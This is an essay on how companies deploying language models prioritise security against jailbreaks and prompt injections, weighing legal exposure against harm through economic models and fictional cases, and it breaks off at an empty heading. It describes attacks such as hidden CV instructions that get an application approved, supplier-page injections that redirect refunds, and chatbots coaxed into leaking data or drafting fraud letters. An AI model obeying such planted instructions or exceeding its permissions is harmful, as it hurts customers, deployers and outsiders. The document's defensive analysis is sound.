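# Compliance-driven versus harm-driven priorities in enterprise model security

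## Deployers, jailbreaks and the difference between legal exposure and harm

Enterprise model security means protecting the AI models that companies use in their products and operations from misuse and manipulation. Most of these are large language models, which take in and produce text and increasingly also take actions such as searching databases, sending emails and issuing refunds. A bank, hospital or shop usually buys access to a model rather than training one, then adds its own instructions, data and software connections. Attackers have many different goals, and no company can defend against all of them at once, so each has to decide which threats to address first.

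A company with compliance-driven priorities defends first against attacks that could result in a fine, a lawsuit or a regulator's order, while one with harm-driven priorities defends first against those that would do the most damage to anyone, including people who have never dealt with the company. Both approaches often lead to the same choice. People disagree about how often they differ, and about whether laws such as the EU AI Act cause companies to focus on avoiding fines rather than preventing damage.

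### Who controls which defence

Most business uses of AI involve several parties. The *model developer*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying model. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The *user* is whoever types into the finished system, and may be a shopper, a patient or one of the deployer's employees. The system can also harm people who never use it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European standards body, calls them "affected entities".

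The EU AI Act divides this chain at a different point. Its term *provider* covers whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) split the term for convenience, using one word for the company that builds a model and another for the company that markets it. The wording matters to deployers because, as ETSI points out, a company running an AI system may count as a provider under the Act once it changes that system.

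The model's own behavior is mostly the developer's responsibility. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the usual methods. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add classifiers, which are separate models that flag dangerous inputs and outputs. They attack their own products to find weaknesses, pay outsiders who report more, and let government institutes test models before release. They also set terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, applies to businesses that build on its models and to the end users of their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have made progress but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

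The deployer controls what surrounds the model. It can add *guardrails*, which are filters or limits that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. It decides which tools (connected databases, mailboxes and payment systems) the system may use and how much the system may do with each. It keeps the logs that let an investigator reconstruct an attack, and it can require a person to approve an action before it happens. ETSI requires deployers to keep logs, and requires both developers and deployers to grant a system only the permissions its function needs. It recommends human oversight with a "should", but requires it where a company relies on oversight to control a risk.

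The developer's responsibilities depend on what the deployer bought. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, but that a supplier may leave some security settings for the customer to configure. A company that buys a finished chatbot therefore controls less than one that assembles its own, and it may not know which tasks the supplier has left to it.

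The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tries to end this confusion by naming exactly one accountable party for each component. In one of its examples, an attack gets a customer chatbot to expose personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's builder is accountable for its guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the records. The deployer is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having an incident plan. CoSAI leaves liability to the law and to contracts, so a court could still make the deployer pay for a failure that the framework would assign to the developer.

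### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is user input that makes a model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, that make it act against the interests of the user or the deployer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant with no access to the system hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does so.

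*Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on planting flaws in AI-written code, observes that in a jailbreak the attacker is the user and the victim is often unclear. A prompt injection usually has an obvious victim, in this case the recruiter. The difference matters legally because a lawsuit requires a plaintiff.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw the boundary differently in *SoK*, a survey of injection research. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's training taught it to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, which is text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The categories overlap. On these definitions, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection. Under the definitions above, this is a jailbreak because the user is breaking a safeguard, in this case the shop's. That wider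 sense of "jailbreak" suits deployers because they have to defend their own rules as well as the developer's.

In practice, companies often put both kinds of attack under one heading. The most widely used list of risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, and OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition as a guide for both developers and security chiefs. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, the foundation's definition of prompt injection was close to jailbreaking in 2023 and had widened by 2025 to include hidden instructions. The current definition, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. ETSI has a single entry, "adversarial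 attack", for all specially crafted inputs that produce errors or unintended outcomes. Legal duties also encourage companies to group the attacks together, because these duties tend to depend on the outcome. A privacy regulator wants to know whether the company protected its customers' records, and how the attacker got in matters mainly as evidence of how careful the company was.

The shared heading can mislead a buyer of security products, because a filter that catches improper requests from users may do little against an instruction buried in an invoice. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, since current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow. David C therefore advises constraining the system's actions with ordinary software, logging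 its tool use, and distrusting any product that promises to "stop" injection. David C also passes on the rule of thumb that a model should have only a party's privileges while it reads that party's text.

### What a successful attack achieves

An attack's result matters more than its technique for setting priorities. Five results cover most of what deployers worry about. In the fourth row, an *agent* is a model that carries out tasks through software tools.

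| Result | Example | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing or offensive output | A chatbot insults a customer | The deployer's reputation, sometimes the person insulted |
| Leaked personal data | One customer obtains another's records | The people the records describe |
| Unlawful content | A chatbot defames a named business | The business or person wronged |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | An assistant pays out money or deletes files | The deployer, its users or both |
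| Help with crimes against outsiders | A model drafts messages for a fraud | People with no connection to the deployer |

A single jailbreak or injection can lead to outcomes in more than one row. The OWASP list has entries for two of these outcomes. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, "sensitive information disclosure" means exposing confidential data through an unauthorised channel, and "excessive agency" means that a system can take damaging actions because somebody gave it too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. The deployer largely creates the second weakness, and can largely remove it, by deciding what to connect to the system.

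### Legal exposure and harm

*Legal exposure* is the fines, damages, legal costs and regulatory orders a deployer could face if an attack succeeds, weighted by their likelihood. *Harm* is the loss the attack causes to everyone affected, whoever pays for it. Exposure can fall far below harm when the victims cannot trace their loss to the deployer, or when no law gives them a claim. It can also exceed harm when the penalty for a breach is larger than the loss the breach caused.

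Deployers also have commercial reasons to prevent attacks. A rude chatbot drives customers away, and stolen refunds lose the company money. These losses are harm, not legal exposure, and a company would want to avoid them even without the AI Act. So when a deployer neglects a grave attack in favour of a trivial one, fear of bad publicity may explain the choice just as well as fear of the law does.

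Security standards do not necessarily make a company count other people's losses in full. ETSI lets deployers weigh several factors when they choose controls, including what a control costs and their own "corporate risk tolerance", which the people who may get hurt have no part in setting. By contrast, CNAS proposes a scheme for the US government that would grade a jailbreak without considering legal cost. The criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks as well as in single exchanges, how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are, and how many people could reproduce it.

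Harm is also hard to observe. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners rank prompt injection first in OWASP's top ten, although it would not make the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but practitioners who had overrated the threat could offer the same explanation. Their concern about leaks of sensitive information closely matches the recorded incidents, perhaps partly because laws require companies to disclose many such leaks.

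### A retailer's assistant

Suppose a fictional furniture chain, Pellow, puts an assistant on its website, using a model it buys from a developer. The assistant answers questions, reads suppliers' product pages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Pellow's security team knows of five attacks that work. A user can get the assistant to produce insults, reveal another customer's address and order history, or declare that a named rival sells stolen goods. Instructions hidden in a supplier's page can make it send refunds to a stranger. A user can also get it to write persuasive letters for swindling pensioners who aren't Pellow customers.

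Pellow's lawyer ranks the leaked address first because privacy law spells out the duty, a regulator can impose a fine, and the customer can prove whose system gave the address away. The slur on the rival is second because the rival has lawyers who could sue. The refunds and the insults are next, since Pellow can quietly make good the refunds before anyone complains, and the insults are embarrassing but seldom worth suing over. The swindler's letters are last because a pensioner who loses her savings will probably never learn which chatbot wrote to her.

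A ranking by harm would put those letters first and the refunds second, since a thief can drain money all night before anyone notices. One leaked address usually does modest damage, although it could be deadly for a customer hiding from a violent former partner. The slur and the insults, which a single user sees and perhaps posts online, come last.

How much the two lists differ depends on the details of each attack. If the attack exposed Pellow's whole customer database, the leak would rank near the top of both. If any free chatbot would write the swindler the same letters, fixing the vulnerability at Pellow would protect few pensioners, no matter how terrible the crime. Some fixes also address priorities on both lists. For example, letting the assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders removes the lawyer's biggest worry and protects the customer in hiding.

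### Which attack gets the next unit of effort

Deployers repeatedly make small decisions about how to spend an engineer's next week or the next part of the testing budget. If the goal is to reduce harm, these resources should go where they would prevent the most loss. That depends on how likely an attack is, how much everyone would lose from it, and how far the deployer can reduce that risk. A deployer that prioritizes by legal exposure makes the same kind of calculation but counts only its own expected legal costs.

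A company can comply fully with the law and still rank attacks badly. Pellow can train its staff, keep its logs, write its risk assessment and satisfy every law that applies to it, then spend the following month refining a filter for defamatory remarks while nobody checks the refund tool. A company that misses a filing deadline might still rank attacks well. To show that the law diverts effort from preventing harm, one would need evidence that ranking attacks by legal exposure often gives a different order from ranking them by harm, that companies follow the legal ranking, and that they would have chosen better without the legal pressure. The last point is the hardest to show, because a company with no lawsuits to fear might have done nothing at all.

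There are three competing views of deployers' focus on legal liability. On the *diversion view*, liability leads deployers to spend their limited security effort on the attacks that would cost them most in court, leaving them poorly defended against more harmful ones. On the *investment view*, many deployers spend seriously on security only because of liability, and the resulting protection outweighs any distortion in which attacks they address first. On the *upstream view*, preventing the gravest jailbreaks is the model developer's job, since a developer can strengthen a model for all its customers at once, and a deployer that concentrates on its own legal exposure is doing its proper share.

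## The view that legal liability diverts security effort

Economists of computer security held a version of this view long before companies deployed chatbots. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* opens with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security than the European ones but had much less fraud.

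Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, concluded from cases like this that security problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system does not suffer when it fails. The European banks also spent heavily but badly, as the diversion view alleges companies deploying AI do. But the banks that faced more liability were better defended, so the cash machine cases are not evidence that liability itself makes security worse. They support the narrower claim that security problems arise when the law makes a company pay for some losses but lets it ignore others.

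Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an *externality*. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that the computers' owners might happily pay $100 for software to protect themselves but would hardly pay $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft (the amounts are illustrative). Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. A deployer whose AI agent can be turned on strangers is in much the same position as those owners, except that its agent may be able to send emails and move money.

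### The model and a worked example

The diversion view uses a simple model of how a company chooses security controls. Let Δp be the amount by which a control lowers an attack's yearly probability, L the cost of a successful attack to the deployer, and H the harm to everyone. A deployer protecting its own money funds the control with the largest Δp × L per euro, while society would want the one with the largest Δp × H per euro. L includes lost customers and repair bills as well as legal exposure, so the law accounts for only part of any gap between the two rankings.

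The figures below are fictional. A deployer can buy either of two controls, and each halves the risk of one attack.

| | Attack A: customer data leaks | Attack B: an agent turns on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone (H) | €1m | €10m |
| Cost to the deployer (L) | €2m | €0.5m |
| Yearly probability without the control | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly probability with the control | 5% | 5% |
| Price of the control | €100,000 | €100,000 |
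| Yearly saving for the deployer | €100,000 | €25,000 |
| Yearly harm prevented | €50,000 | €500,000 |

The leak costs the deployer more than the total harm it causes, because the deployer pays a fine on top of its customers' losses. With money for only one control, the deployer buys control A, which is worth four times as much to it as control B, even though control B would have prevented ten times as much harm. The deployer will switch only if attack B costs it more than €2m, which is a fifth of the harm from that attack, and it currently bears a twentieth.

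The deployer ranks the attacks in the wrong order because its share of the harm varies from 200% for the leak to 5% for the hijacked agent. This fortyfold difference outweighs the tenfold difference in harm. If the externality were uniform and the deployer paid for 5% of the harm from every attack, it would spend far too little on security but still rank the attacks correctly.

Liability for leaks diverts effort from the hijacked agent only if the security budget is fixed, as it roughly is when a company has to divide the time of a set number of engineers. Suppose lawmakers cut the fines for leaks until attack A cost the deployer only €0.4m. Control B would now rank first, saving €25,000 a year against €20,000 for control A. But control B would still cost €100,000, and a deployer free to keep its money would buy neither control. When the budget is not fixed, the remedy is to make the deployer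 bear more of the harm from attack B.

A deployer may bear a much smaller share of the harm from one attack than from another because victims cannot trace the cause, damages exceed what the company owns, auditors count the wrong things, or rules lag behind attackers' methods.

### Victims who cannot trace the cause

Suppose only one victim in twenty can find out which company's agent robbed them, and each of those victims recovers the full loss. The deployer then pays €0.5m of the €10m, as in the table. If more than one in five victims could identify the company, the deployer would buy control B first.

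Tracing is difficult partly because of what Anderson and Moore call *hidden action*, where one party's actions affect another party who can't observe them. The pensioner swindled with the help of Pellow's assistant, for example, can't see whether Pellow ignored a known weakness. Disclosure rules that cover leaks but not hijacked agents would widen the gap between the two attacks, even if courts treated both kinds of victim alike.

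The argument fails where the law puts the burden of proof on the company, as it did with American banks, or where the victim has the means to investigate. A payment company that loses millions to a hijacked agent can hire people to find out whose agent it was, while a thousand pensioners who lose a little each probably can't. Companies also may not stay careless about untraceable losses. The European banks stopped being complacent once fraud became an epidemic, although many customers had lost money by then.

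### Damages beyond what the deployer owns

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, and ℓ the loss if it happens. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral company with assets y, smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)y instead if it is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay however careful it was. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

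Suppose the deployer in the example owns €1m and is legally liable for all €10m of harm from attack B. It can lose only €1m, so control B saves it €50,000 a year. Control A also saves it €50,000 a year, because the €2m bill for a leak is more than it owns too. The deployer therefore buys neither control. Limited assets explain why a small company might neglect both attacks, but not why it would prefer to prevent leaks. The diversion view needs one of the other mechanisms to explain that preference.

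This problem may be common among young AI companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI legal services, argues that many firms selling such services are early-stage companies whose potential liability far exceeds their funds. It adds that they often limit their liability through their terms of service. Those terms can reduce what customers recover but normally can't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. The paper bases its argument on the firms' circumstances and doesn't measure how much care they take.

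Shavell identifies several conditions that weaken the argument. One is a negligence rule, under which a company owes nothing if it took proper care. In the example, if courts treated control B as proper care, buying it would remove all of the deployer's expected liability instead of half. The control would then pay for itself once the deployer had more than €1m in assets, compared with €2m under strict liability. Lawmakers could also require a minimum level of assets, although that would shut out small firms that could have covered the losses they were likely to cause. The problem hardly arises for a large bank, whose assets exceed almost any claim.

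Another possible remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for expected losses in advance through its premiums. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it improves care only when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An insurer could probably check whether a deployer requires human approval for large payments, but it would be much harder to check whether the approver reads each request first.

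*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about the developers of the most advanced AI, cites an argument by the economist Beard that limited assets can also act as a subsidy for care. When a nearly insolvent company spends money on security, it gives up money it would have lost in court anyway, so security costs it little and it could, in theory, spend too much.

Adding liability does not necessarily produce more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model and the businesses that build on it. Extra liability raises safety investment directly, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety costs involved. If the law makes the supplier liable, the supplier may pass the cost on through higher access fees, so the businesses could end up paying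 for it.

### Audits that count controls instead of successful attacks

Regulators and auditors tend to ask whether a company has a policy, a filter and a training programme, because outsiders can check for these but can rarely see how many attacks the company prevented. The best-known account of how such uneven measurement affects effort is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies how employers should pay workers who have several tasks.

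"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and drill the basic skills that the tests do. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. If one task pays better, the worker puts all the effort there, so an employer who wants both done must pay the same for extra effort on either. If one task can't be measured, the employer can't pay for extra effort on it, and so must not pay for extra effort on the other.

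Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely penalise delays, since a homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work. Commercial construction contracts often do penalise delays, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

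In security, the model predicts that a team under pressure to pass an audit will work on whatever the auditor checks and spend less time on everything else. Jaco Benadie, a partner at the consultancy EY, gives an everyday example in The Star's *Why ‘compliance’ breeds cybersecurity blindspots*. An auditor asks whether a company has a password policy and accepts a document as evidence, while a security team asks whether people use strong passwords and whether attackers can get around them. Benadie also claims that audit paperwork takes as much as 30% to 40% of security teams' effort, but gives no source.

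Audits are even less reliable when the company being audited chooses the auditor. Anderson compares two schemes for certifying secure products. Under the older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the seller pays a commercial laboratory, so it has a reason to look for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them, although disputed cases are not a representative sample.

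Anderson and Moore report a more systematic finding by the researcher Benjamin Edelman. About 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor, probably because dubious sites had more reason to buy a certificate. Certification may likewise be of little use to a company choosing an AI supplier if the suppliers most eager to have it are those with something to hide.

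The multitask argument can fail in a few ways. It assumes that the two tasks compete for effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, the best reward for the measured task goes up if doing one task makes the other easier. Some AI security tasks overlap in this way. A privacy auditor may demand a list of every database an assistant can reach, and an engineer needs the same list to limit what a hijacked agent could do. A company can also give the measurable tasks to one group and the rest to another. It could have a compliance office and a separate team that attacks the company's own systems, provided the office can't keep borrowing staff from the team. Better measurement would help too. An auditor who tried to hijack the agent and recorded how often it worked would come much closer to rewarding work that prevents harm.

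Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they do some without a bonus. Otherwise, workers on a fixed wage would make no effort. Applying the model to deployers means assuming that a company would protect outsiders to some extent even without a legal incentive. Anyone who doubts this has reason to be wary of concluding from the model that weaker legal incentives would improve security.

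### Rules that move more slowly than attackers

Legislators and standards bodies take years to agree on a list of required controls, and attackers can look for whatever the list leaves out. Anderson illustrates the attacker's general advantage with a program containing a million bugs. In a year, a part-time attacker finds one bug and a well-funded defender finds 100,000, but the defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Ten years later the defender has probably found it, though by then the attacker has found nine others.

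AI makes this harder because the systems keep changing. A rule written for chatbots that only answer questions might require a filter on what they say. A deployer could then give its assistant the power to make payments and still comply fully, even though the rule was not written to cover that risk. Shavell argues more broadly that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise it.

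This argument is weaker if most attackers still exploit old weaknesses, because an old rule that forces companies to fix them can then prevent a great deal of harm. It is also weaker against rules that set a goal, such as limiting what a system can do if an attacker takes control, and let the company choose the method. Anderson himself notes that one fix can sometimes remove a large class of bugs, and that a small enough critical component can be checked thoroughly. Restricting an agent's permissions is a defence of that kind, because an agent that can't issue refunds above €50 can't be tricked into issuing one for €5,000, even by a new attack.

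Flexible rules also have a drawback. A company told to take "appropriate" measures needs someone, usually a lawyer, to say what a court will consider appropriate.

### Lawyers' growing role in security

Woods and Ceross (2021), in *Blessed Are The Lawyers, For They Shall Inherit Cybersecurity*, predict that legal reasoning will displace technical reasoning about security. They expect decisions to depend more on statutes, official guidance, past cases and lawyers' guesses about future ones, and less on what stops attackers, though they don't expect lawyers to take over security departments. They say this is happening because security researchers failed to produce good evidence about which controls work, and the legal system reluctantly filled the gap.

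Venture in Security's newsletter essay *Blessed are the lawyers, for they shall inherit cybersecurity* quotes a paper on the difference between asking whether a control is *effective* and asking whether it is *reasonable*. The first question gives a company a reason to look for something better than current practice, while the second gives it a reason to copy everyone else, because a company that departs from the recommended approach and then suffers a breach will have to explain why. A deployer focused on what is reasonable may keep buying a familiar filter for offensive language when an unfamiliar limit on its agent would protect more people.

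Woods and Ceross take their most striking evidence from research on lawsuits after data breaches. Companies that offered victims free credit monitoring, a service that warns people when someone borrows in their name, were six times less likely to face a lawsuit. Woods and Ceross call this the clearest evidence that any cybersecurity measure works, but note that the monitoring comes after the breach. It reduces legal exposure without preventing attacks. The same research found that lawsuits were six times more likely when the stolen data included financial information. A company that set its priorities by that figure would protect card numbers before, say, the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. These are correlations, however, and companies that offer credit monitoring may differ in other ways from those that don't.

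Liability also encourages secrecy, because details of an attack that would help others defend themselves can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, tested this concern in more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. American courts often let a company keep an investigator's findings confidential if its lawyers hired the investigator to help them give legal advice. Lawyers therefore run many investigations. One industry count found more than 4,000 in 2018, and outside lawyers directed 49% of the security company CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020.

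According to interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers who run breach investigations often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who inside the company may learn the conclusions, and increasingly ask for no final report at all. This is some of the best evidence for the diversion view, because legal exposure visibly makes security work worse. But it concerns what companies in the United States do after conventional breaches, not which attacks on AI systems they choose to prevent. The interviews also don't establish how many later breaches the missing reports would have prevented. Schwarcz and colleagues don't propose abolishing liability. They would keep investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer ran them, and in return require companies to disclose specific technical evidence about each attack.

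The legal profession sees its importance growing, and Fisher and Check (2026) write in *What Is a Cybersecurity Legal Practice, 2.0?* that cyber lawyers have never been more vital. Woods and Ceross allow that the trend could reverse if the cost of attacks grew faster than the cost of lawsuits. They contrast a litigation rate of around 1% with ransom payments that were growing by 1,000% a year. A similar reversal could happen with AI agents if hijacked agents usually emptied their own deployers' bank accounts, because deployers would then take the threat seriously without legal advice. Attacks that harm only outsiders would still be neglected.

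Some security practitioners accept much of this account but draw the opposite conclusion. Chris Hughes, chief executive of Aquia, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that breaches do little lasting damage to share prices, so markets give companies too little reason to protect anyone. Hughes argues that companies would do even less without compliance requirements.

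## The view that legal liability is what makes deployers invest

Hughes told ReversingLabs that companies treat security as a pure cost and, unless forced to act, will keep passing the costs of weak security on to customers and the public for as long as they can. "In the absence of market forces, compliance is all we have left," he said. On this view, a badly ordered list of threats is tolerable, because a deployer that works through half of it protects more people than one with a perfect list and nobody to work on it.

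Hughes says the recent emphasis on regulation and liability has more to do with a company's legal risk than with its risk of attack, which is close to what the diversion view alleges. He disagrees with that view about what companies would do without legal requirements. In his experience, managers are much more likely to listen to their security staff when a requirement applies, though he gives no figures for what companies spent before and after a rule took effect.

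Hughes also calls compliance a floor, not a ceiling. *What It Means to Be Compliant*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly describes it as a foundation of basic security that supports further controls chosen according to risk. A company may never add those controls. *S3E2*, an episode of the Resilient Cyber podcast, which Hughes co-hosts, discusses *surrogation*, the habit of treating a measure as if it were the goal. A company with that habit would stop working on security once it passed its audit.

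### Why a company that pays for all the harm takes the right care

The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability leads companies to take the right amount of care. As in his model of companies with limited assets, society does best when the cost of care, x, plus the expected harm, p(x)h, is as small as possible. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that under strict liability the company pays this whole sum, so it spends the right amount on care without anyone telling it how much. The result holds when care has several components, so a company that paid for all the harm would also divide its effort correctly among different attacks.

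A negligence rule can produce the same level of care as strict liability if courts set the required level correctly, but courts can only require care they can observe. They can't observe, in Shavell's example, how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a court could tell whether a deployer had an employee approve large refunds, but would struggle to tell whether the employee read the requests. Strict liability gives the deployer a reason to care about both, because it still pays for the losses when an employee approves requests carelessly.

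Negligence law also does not limit how much of a risky activity a company does. A deployer that takes the required care owes no damages for attacks that succeed anyway, so it has no legal reason to limit how many conversations its assistant handles.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, accounts for victims who never sue and companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a company spends x on care, causes harm h with probability p(x), is sued with probability q, and has assets y. It minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, and so takes too little care. Even so, companies that could do more harm generally take more care, up to the limit of their assets, because each knows its own risks.

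A regulator can order companies to take care whether or not anyone would sue them. But Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell one company's risk from another's, so it has to set a single standard. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

Two fictional deployers illustrate the trade-off. A successful attack would do €400,000 of harm if it hit one company's chatbot and €19.6m if it hit the other's payment agent. For each company, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 10% divided by (1 + x/€10,000), where x is its spending on care. That gives 10% with no spending, 5% with €10,000 and 1% with €90,000. Only one successful attack in four leads to a claim, and both companies could pay claims in full.

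| Legal pressure | Chatbot company spends | Payment company spends | Care plus expected harm, both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | €2m |
| Liability only | €0 | €60,000 | €380,000 |
| One rule for both, no liability | €90,000 | €90,000 | €380,000 |
| Liability and a weaker rule | €10,000 | €60,000 | €370,000 |
| Ideal care | €10,000 | €130,000 | €300,000 |

Either kind of legal pressure removes about four-fifths of the cost, which illustrates the view that liability makes deployers invest. The size of the gain depends on invented figures and on the assumption that an attack costs the companies nothing except legal claims. A company whose agent could lose the company's own money would take some care even without legal pressure.

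Combining liability with a rule does slightly better than either alone. Because liability already makes the payment company spend €60,000, the regulator can lower the required spending to €10,000 so that the chatbot company doesn't waste money. Shavell proves that a combination is best whenever liability is somewhat weakened. The rule adds nothing if victims always sue and companies can always pay, while liability makes no difference if suits are so rare or assets so small that no company would do more than the rule requires.

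Companies may also misjudge their own risks. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies don't. A furniture shop may not know how easily attackers can hijack an agent, while a government institute that studies such attacks would. The shop would then spend too little on security even if it expected to pay for every loss, and a rule could correct the mistake.

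### Choosing between damages, fines and prescribed controls

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. Shavell suggests that liability suits the typical accident, while significant hazards to health or the environment often need direct regulation.

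The case for making deployers pay damages is stronger when a customer knows what happened, can prove the loss and is dealing with a company that can pay. A refund stolen from a large retailer's customer fits that description. Damages also cost little to administer when attacks are rare, because courts get involved only after someone suffers harm.

Fines can make up the difference when damages understate the harm. Shavell's example is the death of a child or an elderly person, for whom damages based on lost earnings are low. A fine paid to the state can raise the cost to the company without changing what the victims receive. In a deployer's case, it is similarly hard to put a dollar figure on the fear felt by someone whose address has leaked. Fines can also make up for victims who don't sue. If one attack in four leads to a payment, a total penalty of four times the harm restores the incentive,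 provided the company can pay it. But a large fine for leaks and none for hijacked agents would cause the distortion that the diversion view describes.

A less common method is to charge the company in advance. Shavell considers a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. It could not pay the $1m, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected loss. To set such a tax for AI deployers, a government would need to know how likely each attack is.

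Prescribed controls make the most sense where victims don't know they have been harmed or the company couldn't pay them. Shavell mentions people exposed to an odourless, invisible carcinogen, and the pensioner swindled with a chatbot's help is in a similar position. The authorities must then know which precautions are worth their cost. It also helps if the precautions are easy to check, like the height of a factory chimney. The authorities could probably check just as easily whether an agent can send money without human approval.

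### British and American cash machines

Anderson's comparison of banks is the best-known example of liability changing how companies protect a computer system, and he gives the details in two papers from the early 1990s. In the United States, Dorothy Judd denied making cash machine withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Anderson writes in *Liability and Computer Security* that the judge ruled Citibank couldn't claim its systems were infallible, because this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud.

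British bankers said such a policy would lead to a huge number of false claims, but these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, banks installed cameras at cash machines to settle disputes.

According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, so staff could steal from customers knowing that they were unlikely to be caught. Most of these thefts appeared as withdrawals near the victim's home or workplace, which the banks took as evidence that the customer had been careless. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't monitor patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a British minister put the error rate at no more than two in three million transactions. The figure rose in stages to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers.

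Yet the British banks bought more security equipment. They handled customers' PINs with hardware security modules, which Anderson describes as basically a PC in a safe. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, and of at least 1,000 that processed their own transactions, only about 300 had installed the modules by late 1990. Anderson concluded that the modules' real function was "due diligence rather than security". British banks wanted something to point to when customers complained, while American banks would gain only the security itself, which they generally didn't think was worth the price.

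The case counts against the view that liability works by making companies spend more. It is better evidence that a company chooses its defences well when it has to bear the loss. The British purchases fit the diversion view, since the banks were buying a way to win disputes. The difference lies in the legal rule, because an American bank had to refund the customer however impressive its hardware was, whereas a British bank could win by appearing secure.

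The evidence for this well-known story is thin. Anderson did the research while advising the customers suing British banks, and relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published work. These sources are good for learning how fraud happens, but poor for measuring how much less of it American banks suffered. His spending comparison covers only one type of equipment, not whole security budgets.

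A bank customer can see a strange withdrawal on a statement and knows which bank to blame. A refund rule could work much the same way when a deployer's AI agent misuses a customer's account, but it would not help a stranger who never learned which agent was involved.

### Legal shields for following a standard

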